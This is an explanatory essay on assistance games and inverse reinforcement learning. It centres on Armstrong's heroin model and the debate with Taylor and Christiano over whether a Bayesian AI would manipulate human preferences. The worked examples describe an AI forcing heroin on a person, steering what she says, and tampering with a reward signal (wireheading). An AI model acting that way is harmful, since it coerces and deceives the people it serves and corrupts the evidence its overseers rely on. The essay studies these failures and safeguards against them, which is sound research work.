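# How an agent that treats human preferences as fixed can still manipulate them

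## How a machine can learn what a person wants by playing a cooperative game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as the assistance game, is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of giving machines objectives that match those of the people they serve. The machine's task is to maximise the person's utility, but the designer does not specify what that utility is, so the machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour. A utility function here is a numerical ranking of outcomes, often called a "reward function" in the literature.

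The model treats the person's utility function as a fixed fact, which the machine can discover but cannot alter. In the same year, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a machine trying to satisfy people's preferences could still swap them for ones that are easier to satisfy, an old worry that this assumption seems to rule out. His *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes a machine that treats preferences as unchangeable and forces heroin on someone anyway. The argument depends on details of how the machine learns.

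### Inferring a utility function from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given utility function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the utility function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave early methods for IRL in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and ran into a problem the field still faces, which is that many utility functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a function that values all outcomes equally fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

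Economists had been working on much the same problem under another name. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that formulas now common in IRL closely match the logit models econometricians use to estimate preferences from choices, and that both fields face the same ambiguity. IRL still works at scale. In the largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of, a team working on Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

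*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) handles the ambiguity by assigning a probability to each candidate utility function and revising those probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. The assistance game keeps this Bayesian form but changes the relation between the machine and the person. In plain IRL, the machine watches the person, infers a utility function and adopts it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to both the passive watching and the adopting. A machine that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should help her get coffee rather than come to want it for itself. She would also teach the machine better by explaining the steps and pointing out where the spare coffee is than by just making coffee efficiently while it watches, and the machine would do better to ask about the buttons.

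### The assistance game

The formal game has two players, the person and the machine, each with a set of actions. The world has a set of states s, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions. The utility function U(s, h, a; θ) depends on the state, the person's action h, the machine's action a, and a parameter θ from a set Θ of possible parameters. The game also has a starting distribution P₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later payoffs count.

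The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but the machine knows P₀. At each step both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same payoff, U. The machine's choices may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the payoffs, so it cannot infer θ directly from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible values of θ, so the machine can discard the rest of the history.

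In one example of such a game, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, and the machine starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. Suppose it assumes that a person with θ below 1/3 makes two staples, one with θ above 2/3 makes two paperclips, and anyone in between makes one of each. If the person makes two staples, the machine concludes that θ is below 1/3, and its best plan is to act on the average of the remaining values, 1/6. It therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected worth of 75, compared with 50 for 50 of each and 15 for 90 paperclips.

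The person also has a reason to consider what her actions will teach the machine. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples, and the machine expects her to maximise only her own immediate payoff. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than a mixed pair, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the machine to make ninety more, worth 45.9, while a mixed pair leads it to make fifty of each, worth 50. By making the mixed pair, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. She teaches because she and the machine share a payoff, so teaching does not have to be programmed into the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same effect in a simulated kitchen, where a person who wants soup starts with the tomatoes because the sandwich does not use any. Pairs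 that played the assistance game optimally always cooked the right dish, but pairs in which the person acted as though the machine had nothing to learn failed up to half the time.

### Prior, response model and predictive model

All of this learning depends on an assumption about how people act on what they want. Three things need separate names here because the later argument depends on what happens when they differ.

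The *prior*, P(θ), is the machine's set of probabilities over utility functions before it has seen any behaviour. The *response model*, μ(h | θ, a), gives the probability that a person with parameter θ does h after the machine does a. The *predictive model*, P(h | a), gives the probability that the person does h after the machine does a, without specifying what the person wants. A supermarket could build an excellent predictive model from its sales records. The records might show that shoppers buy more chocolate when it is beside the till, but not whether they like chocolate more when it is there.

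The prior and the response model together imply a prediction of their own:

M(h | a) = Σ_θ P(θ) μ(h | θ, a)

In a textbook Bayesian agent, this implied prediction is the only predictive model. A designer could add a separate forecaster, whose predictions might then differ from the implied ones. Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, set out the components this way in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, while trying to reconstruct the agent he had in mind.

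The office-supplies game shows how much the machine's estimate depends on the response model μ. Under the rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, two staples leave the machine with an average θ of 1/6. Under a rule with a single cut-off at 1/2, which is how a person behaves if she maximises only her immediate payoff, the same two staples leave it with an average of 1/4. Armstrong complained that CIRL has no proper model of a human being, beyond a player who knows the utility function. This seems fair as a description of the bare definition, since somebody has to supply μ.

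The simplest candidate is *perfect rationality*: given θ, the person always takes an action with the highest expected utility. It is brittle, since one slip of the hand has probability zero under the true θ and so rules it out for good. Most work uses noisy or *Boltzmann* rationality, under which better actions are likelier but none is impossible:

μ(h | θ, a) = exp(β Q(h; θ, a)) / Σ_h′ exp(β Q(h′; θ, a))

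Q is the total utility the person can expect from doing h, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. As β falls towards zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows without bound, she chooses only among the best actions (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

Designers usually pick β by hand, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods still require this. In that paper's grid-world tests, a slight underestimate of the person's rationality did less damage than an overestimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier found that the machine did best in a navigation task with an intermediate β. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, too many values of θ predicted the same path. The formula also underlies reinforcement learning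 from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard practice in RLHF also holds β fixed.

The formula allows for random slips but cannot represent systematic error. Under any positive β, a person who reliably chooses the worse of two options appears to prefer it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes one ordinary case, a person who is still learning how to get what she wants.

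### A small update, with tea and coffee

Suppose a machine makes hot drinks for one person, who prefers either tea or coffee. Her preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Based on information about people in general, the machine starts with a probability of 0.4 that she prefers coffee. It uses a Boltzmann model of her choices with β = 1.39, which gives her an 80 per cent chance of picking her preferred drink when it offers both.

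In the morning she picks coffee. By Bayes' theorem the probability that she prefers coffee becomes

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

Had she picked tea, it would have become

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14

In the afternoon, the machine has to make her a cup without asking. Without evidence from the morning, it would make tea and be right with probability 0.6. After watching her choose in the morning, it makes whatever she picked and is right with probability 0.8. So the machine has a reason to look for evidence about her tastes, solely because the evidence helps it serve her better.

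### Why a fixed θ looked like a safeguard

Nothing the machine does can change θ. Taylor, in the comments on Armstrong's post, described CIRL as treating the true utility function as a "historical fact", and the equations in Malik and colleagues' work include a factor that gives probability zero to any future in which θ differs from its present value. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a looser form of this assumption. In its repeated game, the person's preference may differ from one round to the next, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant still can't influence it.

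The machine's actions do affect its own belief about θ, and one might fear that it would steer the belief instead. It could arrange to see evidence that the person has cheap tastes, and then cater to those. Probability theory forbids this, at least from where the machine stands. The relevant law says that the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely the machine thinks it is, equals the prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007); statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. In the tea and coffee case the machine expects her to pick coffee with probability 0.44 and tea with probability 0.56, and

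0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.40

which is where it began. The general proof takes one line. The posterior after h is P(θ) μ(h | θ, a) / M(h | a), so its average over h is

Σ_h M(h | a) × P(θ) μ(h | θ, a) / M(h | a) = P(θ) Σ_h μ(h | θ, a) = P(θ)

M cancels, and the probabilities in μ sum to one for every a. The machine can choose an action that gives it more or less evidence, but it cannot expect that evidence to favor the conclusion it prefers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this point against Armstrong in the comments on the same post, arguing that Bayesian beliefs about values have this property for any sequence of actions, provided the machine's actions don't causally affect the values. Fixing the values before the machine's first action is enough to meet this condition.

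The proof is sound, but it weights the outcomes by M, the machine's own forecast, which the machine builds from its own μ. An observer who knows the frequencies f(h | a) with which the person really acts calculates the average posterior as P(θ) Σ_h f(h | a) μ(h | θ, a) / M(h | a), where f and M generally don't cancel.

Suppose the machine can move the tea to a high shelf, and that she will then take coffee nine times in ten whichever drink she prefers. Its response model makes no allowance for shelves and still has her picking her favourite 80 per cent of the time. The observer expects the machine's probability that she prefers coffee to go from 0.40 to

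0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.143 ≈ 0.67

Her tastes have not changed, and under the machine's own μ no drift was expected. A correct response model would give coffee a probability of 0.9 for both tea-drinkers and coffee-drinkers once the tea is out of reach. Her choice would then carry no information, and the machine's estimate would stay at 0.40.

Economists know a milder form of this asymmetry. *Information Validates the Prior* (*American Economic Review: Insights*) concerns two Bayesians with different priors. Under certain ordering conditions, each expects better information to bring the other's average estimate closer to her own starting point, although neither expects her own beliefs to drift.

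So conservation of expected evidence protects the person only relative to the machine's response model, μ. If the machine predicts her behaviour using μ alone, it does not foresee how the shelf will affect her behaviour and so cannot aim for that effect. If it has a separate, accurate predictive model, it does foresee the effect. If tea is then costly enough to make, the machine calculates that it will deliver more utility by moving the tea.

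## The heroin example worked through

The machine that moves the tea uses one account of the person to predict her and another to interpret her, and the two disagree. Taylor suspected that Armstrong's argument needed such a machine. Armstrong replied that the two accounts need not disagree, because a machine that assumes people are rational can explain any behaviour by attributing odd enough preferences to them. If people seek out more heroin after someone forces it on them, the machine concludes that they must like heroin when it is forced on them. By the same reasoning, he wrote, a person who says at gunpoint that she is perfectly happy must enjoy having a gun pointed at her.

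Six days after the post that began this exchange, he turned the reply into a small numerical model, *Heroin model*. The forum's list of recent posts, in MrMind's *Open thread, Oct. 03* (2016), dates it to 21 September 2016 and shows a second posting the next day.

### Two actions and twenty-five utility functions

The AI in the model either forces heroin on a person (F) or does not (not-F). She then responds in one of five ways: she strongly seeks out heroin (a++), seeks it out (a+), is indifferent (a0), avoids it (a-) or strongly avoids it (a--). These responses have almost no value to her in themselves and matter only as evidence of what she wants. She will strongly seek out heroin if the AI forces it on her (a++ after F) and avoid it otherwise (a- after not-F).

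At first the AI knows neither these facts nor her utility function. Five of the candidate functions are simple. Under U(++), she gains 2 if the AI forces heroin on her and loses 2 if it doesn't. Under U(--), the reverse is true. U(+) and U(-) work the same way with 1 in place of 2, and U(0) is always zero.

The other candidates are *compound* utility functions, in which the value of heroin depends on what the AI did. Armstrong writes U(++,-) for a person who strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on her and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. The first entry gives the score for F, from 2 for ++ down to −2 for --. The second gives the score for not-F with the sign reversed, since going without heroin is good for someone who wants to avoid it. So U(++,-) scores F at 2 and not-F at 1. Each entry has five options, which gives 25 functions. Five of these, such as U(++,++), are the simple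 ones, so 20 are new.

Preferences often depend on circumstances. Most people want to carry an umbrella only when it rains, and an AI that could not represent this would be a poor assistant. The heroin case is odd because the circumstance is the AI's own act, but Armstrong pointed out that it need not be. The AI could equally model her as liking heroin whenever some unrelated event X happens, where X occurs only alongside the forced dose. Banning preferences about the AI's own conduct would therefore not solve the problem.

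For the response model μ, Armstrong assumed a perfectly rational human. With U(++) she always does a++, and with U(++,-) she does a++ after F and a- after not-F. There are 25 possible pairs of responses, and each pair fits exactly one of the 25 utility functions, so nothing she does can count as a mistake. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices, an approach called revealed preference, make much the same assumption. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) object that people are often far from rational, and that even irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can influence them.

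### The decision before and after the AI learns the facts

Armstrong begins by giving the AI sensible beliefs. It assigns probability 0.45 to U(--) and 0.45 to U(-), and the remaining 0.1 covers the other 23 functions. To put a limit on the scores he takes the worst case, in which the whole of that 0.1 sits on U(++):

score of F < 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

score of not-F > 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

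The AI leaves her alone. If the 0.1 lies evenly across the 23 functions instead, the scores are −1.34 and 1.34.

Now suppose that before it acts, the AI learns all about human beings, including that F leads to a++ and not-F to a-. A rational person with U(--) would have strongly avoided heroin in both cases, and one with U(-) would have mildly avoided it in both, so the AI rules out both functions, which together had probability 0.9. Only U(++,-) fits, so it now has probability 1. F then scores 2 and not-F scores 1, so the AI forces the heroin on her.

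If her real utility function is U(-), the AI has just picked an action worth −1 to her over one worth 1. Armstrong's diagnosis is that μ is wrong about forced doses. Heroin overrides her motives, so that after F she does a++ whatever she wanted before. The true response model, which he calls μ′, therefore has

μ′(a++ | F, U) = 1 for every U

and her craving after a forced dose carries no information about her utility function.

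Armstrong left the example there, without working out what the AI would do under μ′. The calculation is short, and the figures that follow are an addition to his. Her response to not-F is still informative, and it fits the five functions whose second entry is "-": U(-), U(++,-), U(+,-), U(0,-) and U(--,-). With the 0.1 spread evenly, each of the four compound functions began with probability 0.1/23, or about 0.0043. The probability of U(-) becomes

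0.45 / (0.45 + 4 × 0.1/23) ≈ 0.96

and each of the four others ends at about 0.009. The scores are

F: 0.963 × (−1) + 0.0093 × (2 + 1 + 0 − 2) ≈ −0.95

not-F: 1

The second score is exactly 1 because all five functions agree about not-F. With the same prior and the same facts, the AI now leaves her alone.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) later generalized the example. It describes a person by a utility function and a *planner*, which maps utility functions to behaviour and includes all her rationality and bias. The paper considers two planners, one that is always rational and one that is rational until the agent overrides her and then produces whatever behaviour the override dictates, regardless of what she wants. It also considers two utility functions, an ordinary one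 and a "twisted" one that agrees with it while the agent leaves her alone but, after an override, values exactly what the override makes her pursue. In the heroin example, the ordinary function is U(-) and the twisted one is U(++,-).

That gives four combinations. Her behaviour eliminates only the rational person with ordinary wishes, who would have acted the same way in both situations. The other three all predict her behaviour perfectly. She may be rational with twisted wishes, overridden with ordinary wishes, or overridden with twisted wishes, in which case the override happens to have pushed her into doing what she wanted anyway.

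Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding by regret, the gap between what she gets and the best she could have got, measured by her own utility function. An agent overrides her when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret. If the agent forces heroin on her, she loses 2 under U(-) and nothing under U(++,-), so the definition can't determine whether the agent overrides her until somebody has settled which utility function is hers. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge the awkward consequence that, because the definition has no natural default, an agent counts as overriding an irrational person if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational.

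The paper's everyday example is milder than heroin. A system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

### Why the AI does not notice that something is wrong

Under the assumption that she is rational, the AI's probability for the true facts was the same as its probability for U(++,-), which is 0.1/23, or about 1 in 230. It would be lower still under the prior Armstrong had in mind, which favours simple functions over compound ones. Under μ′ the same facts had a probability of about 0.47, more than a hundred times higher. A person who lost a bet at 230 to 1 might go back over her assumptions. The AI has no way of doing so, as Bayes' theorem shows:

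P(U(++,-) | facts) = (0.0043 × 1) / 0.0043 = 1

The small number appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Updating only compares the hypotheses in the prior with one another, and all 25 share the same μ, so no evidence can count against μ.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe this as a limit on Bayesian agents in general. Such an agent can only come to believe hypotheses to which it gave some probability at the start, so the truth must be "always already partially believed" before it can become known. Statisticians get around this limit by checking the model separately from the updating. They simulate data from the fitted model, compare the result with the real data, and reject the model if the two differ badly, even if they have no replacement. For example, in their work on American elections, Gelman and Shalizi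 had assumed that income affects voting equally in every state. Graphs showed that the model did not fit, and they replaced it without computing the probability that it was true. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is not easy either, because someone has to specify how probable the data are under it, and that choice can change the conclusions considerably.

A check of this sort on one person would not be conclusive. Each of the other 22 unlikely patterns also had a probability of 1 in 230, and the chance that her response would depend in some way on the AI's action was about 0.09, so such a response would not be very surprising. The evidence is much stronger with more people. Suppose the AI learns the same facts about three people and treats their utility functions as independent draws from its prior. The chance that all three show the heroin pattern is then about 1 in 12 million. A statistician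 would reject the model at that point, but the AI concludes that all three have U(++,-).

In statistics, μ is called the likelihood. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data gradually reduces the effect of a bad prior but generally does not fix a bad likelihood. One common remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight. This would not help the AI, because its μ consists entirely of zeros and ones, which stay the same when raised to any positive power.

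### Better prediction and worse conduct

One of the two lessons Armstrong drew from the model is that getting better at predicting people made the AI behave worse. The well-behaved AI gave her actual responses a probability of 1 in 230, and the one that forced heroin on her predicted them with certainty. Anyone who tested the two for accuracy would have preferred the second. The knowledge did no harm by itself, since under μ′ the same facts rule out U(--) and leave the AI with a better idea of how much she dislikes heroin. But the result undercuts the hope that an AI will treat people well once it understands them well enough, if understanding means being able to predict what they will do next.

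The example also shows that assuming a fixed θ does not protect her. The AI has manipulated nobody, judged by μ. It discovered a fixed fact about her, that she was always the sort of person who would enjoy forced heroin, and it served that wish. But judged by μ′, it behaves just as it would if it were replacing her preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. Her utility function stays the same in both accounts, so the assumption holds throughout the episode.

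A commenter on *Heroin model* disputed the phrase "easier to satisfy". Addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy, but the AI might still give them heroin because they seek it so strongly. An AI that aimed for easily satisfied preferences would instead do something like make people wish for the speed of light to exceed 100 metres per second. The objection is a good one for the two-action model, where the AI responds to signs of strong desire and has no general tendency to favour wishes that are easy to satisfy.

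Armstrong answered that heroin was only the first step. Once she depends on it, the AI could offer her a dose for confirming that her true utility function is r, and if it assumes she is rational, it would accept her answer whichever r it chose. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a visible flaw. Armstrong's sketch has at least one gap, because a rational person who badly wants the dose has a reason to lie, and a machine that knows about the offer should allow for that. He stipulated that the heroin on offer is short-term, presumably so that no rational person would misstate her deepest wishes to get it, but he did not work this out as he had the two-action case.

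### What the result depends on

The model reaches its conclusion under four conditions, and changing the numbers shows how much each of them matters.

The prior has to include compound utility functions. If the AI considers only the five simple ones and assumes she is perfectly rational, her behaviour has probability zero under all of them, so the posterior is undefined. If the AI allows for rare, equally likely slips, it can explain her behaviour by U(-) with a slip after F, or by U(++) with a slip after not-F. Which explanation is more probable then depends on the prior. If the other three simple functions share a total prior probability of 0.1, U(-) has a posterior probability of about 0.93 and the AI leaves her alone.

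The AI also has to be certain, or nearly certain, of the wrong response model, μ. Suppose it gives μ′ a small prior probability and μ the rest. Her behaviour is 107.5 times likelier under μ′, and the AI prefers F only if it still gives μ a probability above 0.66 after observing that behaviour. This requires a prior for μ′ below 1 in 211, so a prior of 0.5% that heroin overrides people's motives would have been enough to protect her. Her behaviour can be explained either by heroin overriding her motives or by an odd utility function, so this protection depends on the AI giving odd utility functions a low prior. A higher prior for compound functions would weaken it.

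Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that gives the twisted utility function only a small probability ε but overrides the person anyway, because the gain if that function is right outweighs the likely loss. They compare this to Pascal's wager. With the heroin model's scores, this is a bad bet. If the AI gives U(++,-) probability ε and U(-) the rest, F has the higher expected score only when ε is above two thirds. At ε = 0.01, the forced branch would have to score more than 199 instead of 2. But their agent can choose which motives to install. It can look for a goal that is very easy to achieve and whose pursuit barely damages what she ordinarily wants, and then even a small ε may be enough for the agent to override her.

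Armstrong's AI knows both of her responses before it acts. The table gives the scores for an AI that assumes she is rational and knows only some of the facts, again with the 0.1 spread evenly.

| What the AI knows | Score of F | Score of not-F |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| Only that not-F leads to a- | −0.95 | 1 |
| Only that F leads to a++ | 2 | 0 |
| Both responses | 2 | 1 |

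The AI's incentive to force the dose comes entirely from knowing how she would respond to force. An AI that knows only how she behaves when left alone reaches the same scores as one with the correct response model. One that knows only how she behaves after a forced dose has an even stronger incentive to force it than Armstrong's AI. Knowing both responses narrows the 25 functions down to one, but the incentive depends on knowing, before acting, what force would do. The dispute with Taylor and Christiano was mainly about how an AI could know this in advance and whether a proper Bayesian agent would ever act on it.

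Finally, the forced branch has to score higher than the unforced one. Of the 25 possible patterns of response, the one Armstrong chose is the only one in which she avoids heroin when left alone and the AI forces it on her anyway. The two actions would have tied at 2 if she had strongly avoided heroin, or at 1 if the forced dose had left her seeking it less desperately. A finer scale would produce more such cases, but only where the craving after the dose is stronger than the aversion before it.

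A deeper difficulty came up in the comments on *Heroin model*. The person has no say in whether the AI forces heroin on her, so her behaviour cannot show how she ranks the outcomes with a forced dose against those without one. Subtracting 1000 from U(++,-) for everything that happens after a forced dose gives a new function that predicts exactly the same responses, but an AI that believed it would never force heroin on her. In the heroin model, subtracting anything more than 1 is enough. The scores of 2 and 1 are therefore stipulated, and the AI could not have learned them from watching her.

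Armstrong explained that he had first thought of the problem in terms of reward signals, and had taken the strength of her later behaviour as a measure of how much reward she was getting. The commenter asked why desperate seeking should show that heroin feels wonderful, when it might equally show that going without has become terrible. Armstrong conceded the point. The commenter also proposed comparing the branches by whether she tries to bring about or prevent whatever separates them. If she does neither, the AI should score the branches equally and has no reason to interfere. In the heroin model she never gets the chance, because the AI acts first.

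## Whether a consistent Bayesian agent can behave this way

Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* claims that any agent whose goal depends on what it learns has a reason to learn something convenient, and that if it can predict and manipulate people, it will get them to confirm whichever utility function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought that giving the agent several models of human rationality would not help, because it would steer its choice among those too. In the comments, Christiano wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that manipulates people in this way.

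### Christiano's dilemma

Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation that would do this. Some designs certainly mishandle their own future learning, and an essay on Arbital, apparently the one Christiano linked to, describes one. A robot delivering an item assigns probability 0.6 to the customer wanting it at home and 0.4 to the office. Delivering to the right place scores 1 and to the wrong place 0. The robot maximises whichever utility function seems most likely. One route home passes the restaurant where the customer is having lunch, and a customer who wants the item at the office would say so. Since the robot currently values only home delivery, it scores this route at 0.6 and a route that avoids the customer at 1. It would accept a detour that lowered its score by up to 0.4 to avoid being corrected.

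One of the essay's two repairs gives the robot a single goal that never changes, which is the customer's utility as estimated from everything the robot will ever observe. Passing the restaurant now scores 1, because the robot will always end up at the right address, and avoiding it scores 0.6. The robot would pay up to 0.4 to be near the customer. (The other repair has the robot learn what people think of robots that dodge them, and treat that as an instruction.)

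Armstrong replied that calling the goal fixed doesn't tell us much until someone specifies how the robot's estimate of it depends on its observations. If "the customer wants home delivery" means that the customer says so when asked, and the office is further away than the home, the robot will make the customer say it. Christiano answered that a designer who wrote this model down formally would see how odd it was. The natural model treats the customer's words as effects of an existing preference, which the robot has to infer from them.

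He then considered a designer who gets that model badly wrong. The AI assumes that people are perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says she likes death really does. It could easily make her say so, and death is easier to provide than whatever she actually wants. Christiano still saw no reason for it to interfere, because he could find only two cases. Either the AI does not recognise its own effect on her words, so it learns from them but has no motive to influence them, or it recognises the effect and does not take the words at face value.

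He allowed two exceptions, though he didn't think anyone would do either. A designer might dictate how the AI revises its estimates without modeling how the human's preferences lead to what she says, or might model those preferences as something the AI's actions change.

### Taylor's example

Taylor made the same case with numbers. An AI can give a person heroin or withhold it. There is a 40 per cent chance that she likes heroin, in which case it is worth 5 to her, and otherwise it is worth −5. Going without is worth 0. Afterwards she says whether she likes it, and the AI assumes that her answer is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she has had the drug. The score of giving it is

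0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

and the AI withholds it.

Looking ahead to its own later beliefs does not change the AI's mind. The probabilities are the same as in the tea and coffee example, so it expects a yes with probability 0.44, after which its estimate that she likes heroin would be 0.73, and a no with probability 0.56, after which it would be 0.14. Heroin would look worth 2.27 to her in the first case and −3.57 in the second, and

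0.44 × 2.27 + 0.56 × (−3.57) ≈ −1

Wanting to learn her preferences also gives the AI no reason to give heroin in the first round. Suppose we extend Taylor's example slightly by adding a second round in which the AI can act on her answer. It would give heroin after a yes and withhold it after a no, so the second round is worth 0.44 × 2.27, or about 1. But the AI expects her answer to be just as informative without the drug, so giving heroin in the first round scores −1 + 1 = 0 over the two rounds, while withholding it scores 0 + 1 = 1.

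Taylor accepted that an AI which had already given someone heroin would draw the wrong conclusion when that person asked for more. But she argued that the AI would not predict this beforehand, because it expects that a person on heroin is more likely to say no than yes. It therefore cannot plan on a yes.

### An agent with one model for prediction and another for interpretation

Armstrong answered that he was allowing the AI to predict what heroin would do. Taylor then tried to write down an agent that could make this prediction and still learn the wrong thing from it. Her reconstruction has an accurate predictive model, P(h | a), and a separate response model, μ, for working out what the person wants. In the notation used so far, with w for the state of the world that results, it scores an action by

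score(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_w P(w | h, a) Σ_θ [P(θ) μ(h | θ, a) / M(h | a)] U(w; θ)

The agent forecasts her behaviour and the state of the world that follows, then values that state by the utility functions it will by then attribute to her. The expression in square brackets is Bayes' theorem applied with μ. If the forecaster's P(h | a) equals M(h | a), the prediction implied by μ and the prior, the two cancel and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If they differ, the agent can gain by choosing actions for which the difference increases the formula's value.

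Taylor left the formula without figures, but her example supplies them. Suppose the forecaster knows that a person on heroin always says yes, while the response model still has her answering correctly 80 per cent of the time. After the yes, the agent's estimate that she likes heroin will be 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and it can count on reaching that estimate. The score of giving heroin becomes

0.727 × 5 + 0.273 × (−5) ≈ 2.3

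against 0 for withholding it, so this agent administers the drug. The forecaster does not need to be certain. Any predicted frequency of yes above about 61 per cent makes the score positive. If people's tastes match the prior, each dose is still worth −1 on average.

This agent gets around Christiano's dilemma because its forecaster accounts for the effect of heroin on what people say and its interpreter does not. Taylor thought the design was strange. She said it was inconsistent with the literature on inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, and she knew of nobody who had advocated it as a good way to learn human values. Christiano could not see the point of it. He thought that a designer with a bad response model needs a better one, and that adding a second model did not look promising. He asked Armstrong whether anyone had proposed using separate models like this.

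About four months earlier, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had described such an agent, with a safeguard, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns a utility function from a reward signal, and they want to prevent *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with the signal instead of doing its job. For example, a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss might alter its own sensor so that it always reads 1. The agent uses one set of beliefs, B, to predict the signal and another, C, to infer the utility function from it. Its score has the same form as Taylor's, with the reward signal in place of the person's behaviour. After the program tampers with the sensor, a 1 is nearly certain under B. C treats every signal as accurate, so under C a 1 is only as probable as it already was that the position on the board is a win. Everitt and Hutter prove that,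 without a safeguard, this agent maximises the signal just as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

The safeguard is to forbid any action that might lead to a state where B and C assign different probabilities to the signal. Under the remaining actions, the agent's average later belief equals its prior, by the same cancellation that gives conservation of expected evidence, and it has nothing to gain from the signal itself. The designer does not need to list the ways of tampering. In Taylor's example, the forecaster gives yes a probability of 1 after heroin and the response model gives it 0.44, so the rule would forbid heroin. However, someone has to supply a prior over utility functions whose predictions match the forecaster's whenever the signal is honest, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly. Everitt returned to assistance games in a 2017 post, *CIRL Wireheading*,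 which argues that treating observations only as evidence does not make an agent safe from wireheading.

The rule also compares only overall frequencies, so a drug that made people answer at random, saying yes 44 per cent of the time, would satisfy it. The agent would have no special reason to use the drug, since heroin would still score −1, but if it did, it would treat random answers as evidence about her. Armstrong had made a related point to Christiano, using an example he credited to Taylor. An AI that forces someone to answer a question at random leaves its own expected belief unchanged, and nobody would want it to behave like that.

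### Armstrong's own answer

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction outright. The forecaster and the interpreter conflict only if the person's possible preferences are limited to liking heroin or disliking it. If the interpreter can also use compound preferences, it can account for everything the forecaster predicts, and the two agree.

The heroin model formalizes this answer. Once its AI has learned how the human responds, it predicts her craving after a forced dose as well as any separate forecaster could. P and M therefore cancel in Taylor's formula, and forcing the dose still scores higher, 2 to 1. Everitt and Hutter's rule would not forbid it.

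Taylor's example needs only a small change to go wrong in the same way. Suppose the AI uses the 80 per cent rule both to predict and to interpret. It also gives a probability of one in a thousand to a compound preference, under which the person likes heroin (at +5) if she gets it and would not want it otherwise. The AI then reads reports about people it assumes share her tastes. Those on heroin say they like it, and those who have never had it say they don't. A pair of reports, one of each kind, has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under the compound preference and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under either simple one, so each pair multiplies the odds of the compound preference by four. After three pairs, heroin scores about −0.6. After four, the compound preference has a probability of about 0.2 and heroin scores about +0.2. The AI has used a single model throughout and applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

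Christiano's dilemma has a gap, because an agent can recognise that its action will change what a person says without recognising that the change has nothing to do with what she wants. Armstrong's AI foresees what she will say, but believes that her words will truthfully report a preference she had all along for that situation.

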